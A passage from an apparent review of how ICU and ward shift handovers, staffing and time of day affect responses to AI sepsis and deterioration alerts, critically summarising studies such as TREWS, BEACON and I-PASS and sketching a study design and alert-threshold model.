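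Of the patients who arrived during handover, 14.1% died in hospital and 10.8% died in the ICU, compared with 11.8% and 8.0% of the matched patients. Midega and colleagues conclude that arriving during handover did not affect mortality, but their data can't establish that. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.23 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.75), so the true effect could be a small benefit or a serious harm.

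New arrivals are also hard to overlook, because someone has to connect them to a monitor and write their orders. A study of admissions therefore provides little evidence about patients who are already on the unit and look stable, like the man in bed 4.

*Management and outcomes of patients presenting with sepsis and septic shock* (Alsolamy, Al-Sabhan and colleagues, 2018) looked at the tasks themselves, in an emergency department in Riyadh rather than an ICU. Of 1,330 patients with sepsis, 228 arrived within an hour before or after the start of nursing handover.

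| Measure | Arrived around handover | Arrived at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to blood culture | 54 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Median time to lactate result | 162 minutes | 156 minutes |
| Median time to antibiotics | 100 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Died in hospital | 29.4% | 28.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and a difference of five minutes would matter little anyway. Alsolamy and colleagues cite a study of patients with septic shock in which each hour's delay in antibiotics was associated with a 7.6% fall in survival.

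The department's nurses already handed over at the bedside with a written form, and the hospital was running a sepsis campaign with electronic alerts and frequent reminders, all of which should reduce delays at handover. The handover group was also broad enough to include a patient who arrived at 07:50, who would have had most of the early tests after the handover had finished. Including such patients would hide part of any delay.

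Ward patients who deteriorate around shift change may do worse. Fernando, Reardon and colleagues (2018) analysed 6,023 Ottawa patients for whom ward staff had called the rapid response team (*Impact of nighttime Rapid Response Team activation on outcomes of hospitalized patients*). After adjustment for illness and other factors, the odds of death were 30% higher for calls between 06:00 and 07:00, and 34% higher for calls between 23:00 and midnight, than for calls between 12:00 and 13:00. Both hours matched shift changes, particularly those of the ward nurses.

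With 23 hours each compared against midday, about one would be expected to look significant by chance alone. The published intervals also seem too narrow. An average hour had about 250 calls. For two hours of that size, a rough calculation gives an interval of about 0.9 to 1.9 around an odds ratio of 1.30, but the published interval is 1.09 to 1.61.

The early-morning result is more believable than the one before midnight because an American and an Australian study, both cited by Fernando and colleagues, found a higher risk of death for calls between 07:00 and 08:00. In those studies, calls were rarest in the early morning, just before the riskiest hour, so some patients may have been getting worse unnoticed. In Ottawa, staff called the rapid response team within an hour of the first worrying sign for 81% of patients by day and 73% at night. Handover may contribute to this difference, but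 so could tired staff, fewer nurses and having a resident lead the team at night.

### Do fresh eyes catch what the last shift missed?

A change of staff could also help, because the incoming nurse or doctor sees the patient without the last shift's assumptions. If incoming nurses often caught deterioration that their colleagues had missed, emergency calls should rise after handover.

Jones, Bates and colleagues (2005), in *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team*, sorted 2,568 calls from hospital wards in Melbourne by half-hour of the day. The calls went to a medical emergency team, which does much the same work as a rapid response team. Nurses handed over at 07:00, 13:00 and 21:00, and calls increased in the half-hour before each handover. The three one-hour periods centred on the handovers had 401 calls in total, compared with 321 expected at the average rate. The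 busiest half-hour was 20:00 to 20:30, before the night nurses took over, with about 1.8 times the average number of calls.

The outgoing nurses may have found these patients on a last round before writing their reports. They may also have been worried about a patient for some time and not wanted to leave the problem to a colleague, much as emergency doctors in Michigan seemed to send very ill patients to intensive care before going home. The hospital's log did not record who made each call, so it doesn't show which explanation is right, or even whether nurses made the calls.

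Calls also increased after routine observations, which nurses made every four hours from 02:00. One peak, from 14:00 to 14:30, came an hour after the midday handover, when the incoming nurses would have been measuring vital signs for the first time. That fits the idea that incoming nurses notice problems the previous shift missed, but measurements at 14:00 would have caught a low blood pressure whoever took them. Another peak came at 09:00, an hour after the ward doctors started work. Jones and colleagues point out that patients are unlikely to fall ill at set times. Staff found them when they checked, and many had probably been ill for a while.

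Fernando and colleagues cite the Melbourne study by Jones and colleagues, along with another, as evidence that calls are more common after nurses change shift. But the increase Jones and colleagues describe came before nursing handovers. They also suspected that continuous monitoring would weaken the pattern, so it may not hold in an ICU.

The better evidence that a clinician new to a patient can catch missed problems comes from intensive care doctors. Amaral, Barros and colleagues (2014), in *Nighttime Cross-Coverage is Associated with Decreased ICU Mortality*, followed 629 patients who stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours. On some nights the doctor on duty had also looked after the patient during the day, and on others the doctor knew the patient only from the handover. Patients were less likely to die when the night doctor was new to them. Those doctors also ordered more tests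 and changed treatment more often, which suggests that they noticed problems the day doctors had overlooked.

This was an observational study from a single centre, and doctors who covered the same patient by day and by night may also have been working for longer, so tiredness could account for some of the difference. Still, earlier research had linked night cover by a different doctor with errors, and a result in the opposite direction is hard to explain if handovers only lose information. A handover may improve the response to an alert by bringing in someone who has not yet decided that the patient "looks fine" and who goes to check.

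### Structured handover

Many hospitals try to prevent omissions by specifying what staff must say at handover. By 2009, researchers had described 24 memory aids for this. The one with the most evidence is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handover method among residents in nine hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions, mostly of children. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

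The study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed. But harm that staff could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after), as one would expect if better handovers were the cause. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

Later results are more mixed. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers the programme's introduction in 32 hospitals, for adult as well as child patients. In surveys, the rate of major harm that residents reported as due to poor handovers fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3. After months of learning that I-PASS improves handovers, residents may have become less inclined to blame a handover for harm. Several of the researchers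 own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians without ties to the company analysed the data.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or the complications measured.

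Two randomised trials took place in intensive care, both with a stepped-wedge design, in which all units switch from their old routine to a new one at different times, in random order. Six children's ICUs in Argentina adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS in 2018 and 2019. Their handovers became far more complete, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days. The 95% interval for the change ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the 30% drop in the nine-hospital study.

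The other trial, in adult ICUs at two Seattle hospitals, was Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness*. According to UW Medicine's *Protocol improves ICU patient hand-offs at shift changes*, the trial covered 3,240 handovers. Clinicians felt better prepared and reported fewer communication errors. Patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator fell, but not significantly. Fewer than a third of the eligible clinicians took part, and they judged their own handovers.

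The Seattle doctors also wrote fewer orders in the two hours before the morning round, when incoming residents often correct what the night shift overlooked or delayed. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the night shift left less to correct. But a clear, confident handover might also persuade incoming residents that there is nothing to look for. If reassessment by new doctors explains the lower mortality that Amaral and colleagues found, those doctors should keep checking even after an excellent handover.

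The action list is the most useful part of I-PASS for an alert, because it turns "there was an alert" into "take a lactate before 07:30". No trial has measured whether structured handover gets staff to act sooner on alerts that arrive near the end of a shift.

### Protecting the time

Some units try to reduce interruptions instead. Cleveland Clinic's *Nurses Team Up to Minimize Interruptions During the Critical Handoff Period* (2025) describes a project in a neurological ICU. Nurses put up signs, asked visitors to stay away between 06:00 and 08:00 and between 18:00 and 20:00, and learned to put off phone calls that could wait. In a survey six months later, nurses reported 12% fewer interruptions. The project had no comparison unit and did not report patient outcomes.

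Interruptions in the survey included monitor alarms, and an early-warning alert would be another. If a unit protects handover too strictly from interruptions, an alert at 07:05 may wait until 07:30. A nurse or doctor who is not handing over could answer alerts in the meantime, which is easier when nurses and doctors hand over at different times. In the invented example, however, the doctors' separate handover at 07:45 caused a second wait, so staggered handovers work only if somebody who can order tests is free throughout.

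Bedside handover also keeps staff near their patients. With it, the day nurse in the example would have seen the man in bed 4 by 07:20. *Impact of Bedside Handover on Patient Perceptions and Hospital Organizational Outcomes* (Daicampi, Veronese and Cesaro, 2025) lists privacy, lack of time and the quality of the information as the main concerns about bedside handover.

### Summaries written by AI

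Hospitals have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft handovers. The project closest to this report's setting is in the heart and lung surgery ICU at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. According to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute, the software reads the doctors' notes at the end of each shift and sends the incoming senior doctor a summary of every patient.

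Two critical care doctors and two medical students checked the summaries, and 98.4% of the individual checks on facts passed. The test ran 97 cases four times each and scored every run on 23 measures, for a total of 8,924 results. The 1.6% failure rate is low, but the share of summaries with at least one mistake could be higher. DIHI reports no effect on patients or on missed tasks. The doctors disliked receiving the summaries through Microsoft Teams, so the developers are looking for another way to deliver them.

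Other evidence is thinner or less direct. Several hospitals in Taiwan use a language model to draft nursing handovers, and *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that nurses still have to review and correct the drafts. It leaves the types of error and the effect on overtime to later work. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested language models on made-up handover conversations.

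The Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* gives some idea of what might go wrong at handover. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, which are written when a patient leaves hospital, without knowing which version a doctor had written. The AI versions were as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors', and they rejected nine AI summaries outright. An omission at a 07:00 handover can affect care within the next hour, whereas one in a discharge summary may come to light days later at the family doctor's surgery.

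A summary is also limited to what its sources contain. The Duke software works from the doctors' event logs, assessments and plans. In the example, the night nurse marked the alert as seen but wrote nothing about it, and no doctor knew, so even an accurate summary of the doctors' notes would not mention it. Software could instead list every alert that has no completed task, which is simpler than writing prose and would not depend on a tired nurse's notes.

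### What record-access logs could show

Hospital computers record each time someone opens or changes a patient's record, along with the time, the person's role and the item opened. Hospitals originally kept these audit logs for security. In *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (2026), Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson propose using them to study, among other things, "handoff integrity", meaning whether responsibility passes cleanly from one clinician to the next.

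The logs would show how long after the outgoing clinician's last look at a record the incoming clinician first opens it, and whether anyone on the new shift picks up the results that were still pending. If the night nurse in the example last opened the man's record at 06:58 and the day nurse first opened it at 07:45, the log would show a gap of 47 minutes. It would also show that nobody ordered a test until 08:20. Across thousands of handovers, a unit could see whether gaps are longer after late alerts, at weekends or when the doctors and nurses change shift at the same time.

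The log can miss care, because the day nurse may have stood beside the man for ten minutes without touching a computer. A doctor can also open a record and do nothing about it, so a log entry does not prove that anyone acted. Eberhard and colleagues similarly note that a single entry could be ordinary review or a sign of poor coordination, depending on what else was happening. They suggest training a model on the whole stream of entries so that it learns this context, but they have not tested this for handovers.

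They also want hospitals to treat any use of the logs to assess or discipline individuals as high-risk, with separate justification and oversight. There is also a practical reason for this, since nurses who knew that managers were timing their first look at each record could open them all at 07:01 and then start work as before. The log would then no longer show which patients had been waiting.

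## Do staff act on AI alerts, and does the hour matter?

AI early-warning systems usually log every alert and any reply staff enter, so researchers can count responses without filming nurses or timing when they open a record. Response rates vary widely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023 from a sepsis model made by Epic, which supplies hospital record software. At five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C., clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from another sepsis system, TREWS. Acknowledging an alert takes less effort than recording a judgement about the patient, so the true gap is probably even wider.

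### Why an early warning is easy to put off

An early warning often concerns a patient who still looks well, and it may not come with a specific task. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried two sepsis tools. The first was meant to identify patients who already showed signs of severe sepsis, and staff mostly found its alerts redundant because they were already monitoring or treating those patients. A later tool was meant to predict sepsis before it was obvious. Clinicians liked it less, and it led to fewer changes in care. Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo*, review both evaluations and give two possible reasons from the second: "patients' clinical stability at the time of alert" and the lack of agreed actions to take afterwards.

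Nobody tested those reasons separately, and the second tool's accuracy may have mattered as much. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that, outside intensive care, the tool raised no alert for 98% of the patients who did not develop severe sepsis (its specificity), but flagged only 26% of those who did (its sensitivity). If 30 of every 1,000 ward patients developed severe sepsis, the tool would flag about eight of them and 19 of the other 970, so about seven alerts in ten would be false. A doctor who doubted an alert because the patient was stable would usually have been right.

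An experiment on sepsis treatment suggests that AI advice helps more when it recommends a single treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care doctors to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in written cases. The doctors saw one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. Doctors chose a treatment the experts rated as optimal in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without any advice.

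The only statistically significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, and no kind of advice was significantly better than none. The doctors were also working through cases at a desk rather than answering an alert at 06:00. But 23 of them wrote that they wanted to know what to do rather than what to avoid.

The experiment also shows a weakness in counting accepted and dismissed alerts. The single recommendation was optimal only 31.8% of the time, and doctors often improved on a poor one by choosing a slightly different dose or combination. A log with only "accept" and "dismiss" buttons would record that choice as a dismissal, although the advice had influenced it.

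### Do AI alerts change what staff do?

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in an emergency department in Thailand. In the group with AI alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any effect on care or patients. The rest tested only how well a model predicted sepsis.

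The most direct evidence from intensive care comes from a pilot at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) used the pilot to test a standard way of logging medical AI. A system called BEACON recalculated each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. It defined circulatory failure as a raised lactate level together with either low blood pressure or the need for drugs to support blood pressure. After each alert, the system paused further alerts for a set time, and the pauses grew longer for patients who stayed at high risk. The pilot covered 212 admissions over 114 days.

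The researchers compared how soon staff took a lactate test after a circulatory-failure alert and after random moments without an alert in the same patients' stays. Staff took a test within four hours in 74% of cases after an alert and in 60% after a random moment. The hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% interval 1.29 to 2.62), meaning that, during those four hours, staff tested patients who had not yet had a test at an 84% higher rate after an alert. The calculation allowed for the time since the previous test and used only alerts that followed at least eight hours without one.

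Noori and colleagues caution that the alert may not have caused the test, because falling blood pressure could have prompted both. This is a serious objection because BEACON sends an alert when its estimate of risk is high. Patients are likely to be sicker at those moments than at random ones, and a good nurse would want a lactate test even without the alert.

The pilot is part of a randomised trial in which two sub-units of the ICU alternate between periods with and without alerts. If BEACON also calculates alerts during the periods when staff don't see them, the researchers could compare testing after visible and hidden alerts to find out whether seeing an alert affects testing. They have not reported responses by hour of the day.

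The Bern logs did show that the timing of an alert within a patient's stay matters. Of the alerts, 16.5% came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention to the patient. The hospital now withholds alerts during that hour.

In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether alerts from ICUGuardian, a system built on large language models, come early enough to be useful. They replayed the records of 100 past ICU stays hour by hour, giving the system only what staff had recorded up to that point. Three ICU doctors reviewed 46 of its alerts. For each one, the doctors saw the time of the alert and the time treatment actually began, without knowing which was which.

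Of the 46 alerts, 44 came before the treatment, with a median lead time of 4.84 hours. The doctors rated the timing as appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments. Their ratings fell below the acceptable level for alerts more than 12 hours before treatment, which suggests that a very long lead time does not make a warning more convincing.

This was a review of records, and no nurse or doctor received the alerts at the bedside, so it shows when staff could have acted but not whether they would have. The lead time also includes any delay by the original staff. If a doctor noticed a problem at 05:00 and left the treatment until after the morning handover, that wait counts as extra warning time.

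If alerts arrived evenly through a 12-hour shift, with a lead time of 4.84 hours, about 40% of treatments would be due in the next shift. The nurse who receives the alert could reasonably regard those treatments as someone else's task. ICUGuardian anticipated 48 of 61 treatment starts, but 195 of its 271 treatment alerts were not followed by a matching treatment in the expected period.

### Alerts during a staff shortage

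Resident doctors in South Korea resigned in large numbers in early 2024, and Pusan National University Hospital cut its working beds from 1,178 to 880. The hospital was already using DeepCARS, an AI system that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in ward patients. When a patient's score reached 91, the system texted the senior doctor responsible and the ward's nurses.

Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, followed 830 patients who reached that score between March 2024 and February 2025, or about two a day. Doctors responded to 489 of them (58.9%) with what the researchers call active intervention, which meant moving the patient to the ICU, consulting specialists, or agreeing with the patient or family not to use life-sustaining treatment. The other 341 stayed under observation.

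Jang and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that the alerts effectively triggered these decisions, because they had no comparison group without alerts and did not report how long after the alert each decision came. They also did not compare the shortage with an ordinary year, so the effect of short staffing on the response is unknown.

The 41% of patients without active intervention do not represent ignored alerts either, because a doctor might have examined the patient carefully and decided to wait. Waiting often seems to have been the right choice, since far fewer of the observed patients died than of those in the intervention group. The paper's results give the death rates as 1.8% and 38.2%, but its abstract gives 9.7% and 34.8%. Both comparisons exaggerate how well the doctors identified patients in danger, because the intervention group included patients for whom doctors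 had agreed to withhold life support, 65.5% of whom died.

### The TREWS study of the hour

The one detailed study of how the hour affects responses to AI alerts is *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, by Henry, Adams and colleagues. It analysed the use of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins University, at two academic and three community hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The university and some of the researchers earn money from a company that has licensed the technology.

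TREWS displayed each alert as an icon next to the patient's name in the clinician's list, without interrupting anyone. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who clicked on it saw why the system had raised the alert and could record whether the patient had sepsis at that time. The evaluation was optional. A nurse could check the alert first and pass it on.

The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). Clinicians evaluated 53% of these alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Among flagged patients who met the researchers' sepsis criteria on later record review, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated and dismissed the rest.

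Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if a clinician dismissed it or nobody evaluated it in that time. This difference does not measure the benefit of the alert, because doctors order antibiotics sooner when they think a patient has sepsis, with or without an alert. Recording an evaluation within three hours, whatever the verdict, was associated with an order 1.12 hours sooner.

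Henry and colleagues then asked what made a prompt evaluation more likely in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day of it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. To study dismissals, they used 2,463 patients who had a prompt evaluation and a long course of antibiotics, which makes a serious infection fairly certain. Clinicians had dismissed the alerts for 712 of them (29%). The table shows how each circumstance was associated with prompt evaluation and with dismissal, after adjustment for the others.

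| Circumstance | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed although the patient had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert between 07:00 and 15:00 | More often | Less often than later in the day |
| Alert between 15:00 and 23:00 | No significant difference | More often |
| Alert between 23:00 and 07:00 | No significant difference | More often |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | Less often | No association reported |
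| Clinician worked in the emergency department | More often (ratio 1.22) | Less often |
| Clinician had recently used TREWS | More often (ratio 1.22) | Less often |
| Patient lacked key signs of sepsis | No significant difference | More often |
| Patient was severely ill overall | No significant difference | More often |

Clinicians were more likely to evaluate an alert promptly during the day, and more likely to reject a true alert when they evaluated it in the evening or at night. Among the features of the working environment, time of day had the strongest association with dismissal.

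Whether clinicians evaluated an alert depended more on their experience with TREWS than on the hour. At a ratio of 1.22, if 70% of clinicians new to TREWS evaluated an alert in time, about 85% of those who had used it recently would have done so. Familiarity may have made the tool easier to use or trust. But people who like such tools also use them more, so part of the difference probably comes from who the users were, and training would do much less to change that than to build familiarity.

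Clinicians were also less likely to evaluate a new alert promptly when their unit had had many alerts in the past 24 hours, and the result held when the researchers counted only the past six hours. Alert fatigue may explain this, but a unit with many alerts may also have many sick patients and less time for each. The number of patients admitted to the unit in the previous three hours made no significant difference.

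Henry and colleagues suggest that workload explains the dismissals in the evening and at night. Emergency departments fill up during the day, are busiest in the evening and stay busy until 02:00 or 03:00. A doctor with a full department may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to work through the sepsis page. The researchers propose extra support teams at the busiest hours.

Workload is a plausible explanation for the link between time of day and dismissals, but the study's results only partly support it. The link remained after adjustment for recent admissions, though these are a crude measure of how busy a doctor is. Workload also explains dismissals at 05:00 less well than those at 21:00. Other possible explanations include tired doctors, less experienced doctors at night, and slower laboratory results that leave less evidence to support the alert.

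Some dismissals may also have been correct when the clinician made them. Clinicians using TREWS had to say whether the patient had sepsis now, while the researchers judged from the whole record whether the patient had sepsis at all. A doctor who answered "no" for a feverish but stable patient at 22:00 might have been right, even if the patient developed sepsis four hours later. If patients who arrive in the evening tend to be at an earlier stage of their illness, the researchers would count more evening dismissals as wrong without any lapse by staff.

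### What eight-hour blocks hide

Henry and colleagues grouped alerts by when they arrived, not by how long the clinician had been working, so the difference between the blocks, even if fully explained, would be weak evidence about tiredness or handover. A doctor who answered an alert at 06:00 might have been one hour or eleven hours into a shift. A 12-hour night shift starting at 19:00 spans two of the blocks.

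Averaging over blocks of several hours also dilutes short effects. Suppose clinicians evaluate 80% of alerts promptly for seven hours and 40% in the hour before they go home. The eight-hour average is 75%, and that five-point drop could easily be mistaken for a small general effect of night work.

The three-hour limit could hide deferral. If an alert arrives at 06:15 and the night doctor leaves it, a day doctor who evaluates it at 08:30 still meets the limit. The analysis would count this as a prompt response to a night alert, although a patient with possible sepsis had waited more than two hours across a handover. Comparing how many alerts clinicians evaluated within 30 minutes, before and after each shift change, would show such a delay.

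Henry and colleagues also excluded patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours, to make sure that the treatment was related to the alert. A patient whose alert everyone overlooked until the next evening would therefore be missing from the analysis of prompt evaluation. If such cases were more common at night, the study would have understated the effect of the time of day.

It is also mainly a study of emergency departments, where most patients had their first alert. Inpatient units had too few alerts for the researchers to analyse different kinds of ward separately. At least one of the hospitals used TREWS in intensive care, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, but the study gives no separate result for intensive care.

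### What staff say about alerts late in a shift

Interviews and surveys also provide evidence on whether the hour matters, though people may not describe their own behaviour accurately. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. The doctors reported more alert fatigue on after-hours shifts, when they had to cover several wards, and late at night. They also reported more at the end of a shift, when work had piled up.

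The doctors said alert fatigue was also worse at the start of a shift, because they did not yet know enough about the patients to respond properly. This matters when a night nurse or doctor leaves an alert for the day team. The day team may be fresher, but at 07:10 they know less about the patient and may be just as likely to dismiss the alert.

Doctors also gave lower priority to alerts sent to a whole team because, as one put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". One doctor assumed that an automated alert was less urgent than a message from a person. But several said they could dismiss familiar alerts quickly and still take in what mattered, so a fast dismissal is not necessarily careless.

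As far as the researchers know, these doctors received only rule-based alerts, mostly about drugs and routine care. AI alerts might be more relevant and so less tiresome. Newton and colleagues also warn that doctors who come to trust AI alerts may accept them without thinking.

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, that was gradually introducing AI risk scores and prompts. Nurses rated how likely they would be to override the AI in eight invented situations, one of which involved a high risk score for a stable patient. Intention-to-override scores were about 24% higher among nurses on rotating or night shifts than among those who worked only days. These nurses also reported more alert fatigue, more sleep problems and more moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling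 unable to do it.

After adjustment for those factors, the type of shift was no longer a significant predictor. Clej and colleagues infer that shifts act mainly through fatigue, distress and sleep, which is reasonable. But the adjusted result doesn't show that night work makes no difference. If night work causes poor sleep, and poor sleep makes nurses more inclined to override alerts, then adjusting for sleep removes part of night work's effect. Nurses in critical care units also reported stronger intentions to override than other nurses, even after adjustment.

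The survey recorded what nurses said they would do, and a nurse who says she would dismiss a high score for a stable patient may still go and check on a real patient. The hospital had no logs of actual overrides to compare with the answers. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools. The survey also compared people who work nights with people who don't at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the same nurse becomes more dismissive between 20:00 and 06:00.

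### Night records differ from day records

Staff may respond differently to alerts at night. The alerts themselves may also differ, because the model relies on a patient record that changes with the shift.

Monitors record heart rate and blood pressure at all hours, but staff have to order blood tests and write notes. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, show in American ICU records that sicker patients have more laboratory results and more frequent notes. A gap in the record therefore often means that nobody was worried about the patient, but at 04:00 it may only mean that fewer staff were on duty.

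In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason says that charting also varies between hospitals, between units and among nurses on the same unit, and mentions the effect of a busy shift. CONCERN is an early-warning system that estimates risk partly from patterns in nurses' charting. In its trial of 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose teams had the system had a 35.6% lower risk of death. Nurses' behaviour is evidently a useful signal, but changes in staffing and routine will also affect a model that depends on it.

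The Bern pilot shows how large this effect can be. Noori and colleagues looked at patients who went on to develop circulatory failure within eight hours. BEACON's average risk estimate for them was 0.18 when their last lactate test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors test patients they are worried about, so an old result lowered its estimate. The model's developers had looked for this effect and found little of it, but they had left out the times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

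This matters most for patients who look stable, since staff test the others often. If a patient's one routine blood test is at 06:00, the result is 22 hours old by 04:00 the next morning, and the risk estimate may be at its lowest even as the patient gets worse. The nurse would see a falling score and no alert at the hour when her attention is weakest. Noori and colleagues did not compare day with night, so this is an inference from their result. An ICU that uses such a system could check it by plotting the average age of patients' last lactate tests against the hour of day.

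A model's output can vary with the hour even when it does not depend on charting. In Ho Chi Minh City, the same researchers logged alerts from a system that uses a wearable sensor to predict how tetanus will progress. At night, 39.8% of its alerts carried a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day. The researchers suggest that nursing care and procedures disturb the signal during the day, so signs of illness are clearer at night.

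Weekends had fewer high-confidence alerts than weekdays (13.2% against 21.4%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that quiet makes the signal clearer. With only 15 patients, a few very ill people could have produced either difference. The study also can't show whether staff respond differently at night, because it analysed responses only from 06:00 to 16:00, when its clinicians were available.

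These differences make the TREWS result harder to interpret, because TREWS uses laboratory results, vital signs, notes and medication history, all of which may be sparser or older at night. Henry and colleagues adjusted for how ill each patient was, but not for how complete the record was. If night alerts were based on less or older data, clinicians might have had less reason to believe them, regardless of how tired they were.

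### A study that could separate the three clocks

A decisive study would have to separate time of day, hours worked and hours left. For each alert, let *t* be the time of day, *s* the time the clinician's shift started, *w* the hours worked, *r* the hours remaining and *L* the length of the shift. Then

*t* = *s* + *w* and *w* + *r* = *L*.

Varying the start time separates *t* from *w*, and varying the length of the shift separates *w* from *r*. The study also needs each person's actual start and finish times.

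A mix of existing rosters is not enough, however, because people who start at 23:00 may differ from people who start at 19:00 in age, experience or family life. An analysis that adjusts for these group differences cannot fully separate a steady change with time of day from a steady change with hours worked. Rotating staff through several start times and shift lengths in random order would avoid this problem, because the same nurse would answer alerts at 06:00 after seven hours of work in one week and after eleven hours in another. The ROSTERS trial randomised the order of residents' schedules in a similar way, but it measured errors, not responses to alerts.

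Even if staff are randomly assigned to shifts, alerts at different hours are hard to compare because patients and their records change with the hour. The system could calculate every alert but show staff only a random half, for example by alternating periods, as the Bern trial does. Care after a hidden alert shows what staff would have done anyway at that hour for a similar patient. The effect of showing an alert at 06:00 is then the difference in care between visible and hidden alerts at 06:00, and researchers can compare that difference across the hours. Withholding alerts is ethically acceptable only if staff continue their normal monitoring and nobody yet knows whether the system helps patients.

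The main outcome should be the time until someone completes the next step, such as examining the patient or taking a lactate test, and not the time until someone clicks on the alert. The study would also need to record:

- who did the work, and whether it was the shift that received the alert;
- how many patients that person had, and how ill they were;
- how old the main test results were when the model raised the alert;
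- whether the alert turned out to be right.

Such a study would need about 160 alerts in each of two hours of the shift to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a fall in prompt responses from 70% in one to 55% in the other. If alerts arrive evenly through 12-hour shifts, that means about 1,900 in total. Testing whether the effect of showing an alert differs by 15 percentage points between the two hours would take roughly four times as many, or about 7,700. A 20-bed ICU with one alert per patient per day would need just over a year to collect that many. In practice it would need more alerts, and so more time, because alerts for the same patient, or answered by the same nurse, are not independent. Several ICUs together could finish sooner and would provide a wider range of rosters.

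## Can alerts be routed and limited to fit the people on shift?

When a hospital turns on an AI early-warning system in an ICU or ward, it has to decide how many alerts the system sends and who answers them. Both decisions depend on response capacity, the number of patients that the people on shift can check in response to alerts. Capacity usually falls at night, but a fixed alert threshold still flags about the same share of patients.

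### How many alerts to send

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out which threshold finds the most patients who need care when staff can't check everyone. (This is Carri Chan of Columbia Business School, not the Chan who studied emergency doctors near the end of their shifts.)

Suppose staff are responsible for *N* patients on a shift and have time to check *M* of them. Even without an alert, each patient has a chance *p*₀ of coming up for a check, perhaps because a nurse is worried. An alert raises that chance by *D*. The threshold τ is the share of patients whose scores fall below it, so τ = 0.8 flags the top 20%. The expected number of patients who come up for a check is then

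*N* × [*p*₀ + *D* × (1 − τ)].

If this number is smaller than *M*, staff have time left for more alerts. If it is larger, some patients miss out. Chan and colleagues assume that chance decides which ones, roughly as it does when staff take requests in the order they arrive, so a low-risk patient can take the place of a high-risk one.

Their example has 100 patients, 20 possible checks, *p*₀ = 0.1 and *D* = 0.5. The patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the software ranks them perfectly. The average risk in each group determines the last column of the table.

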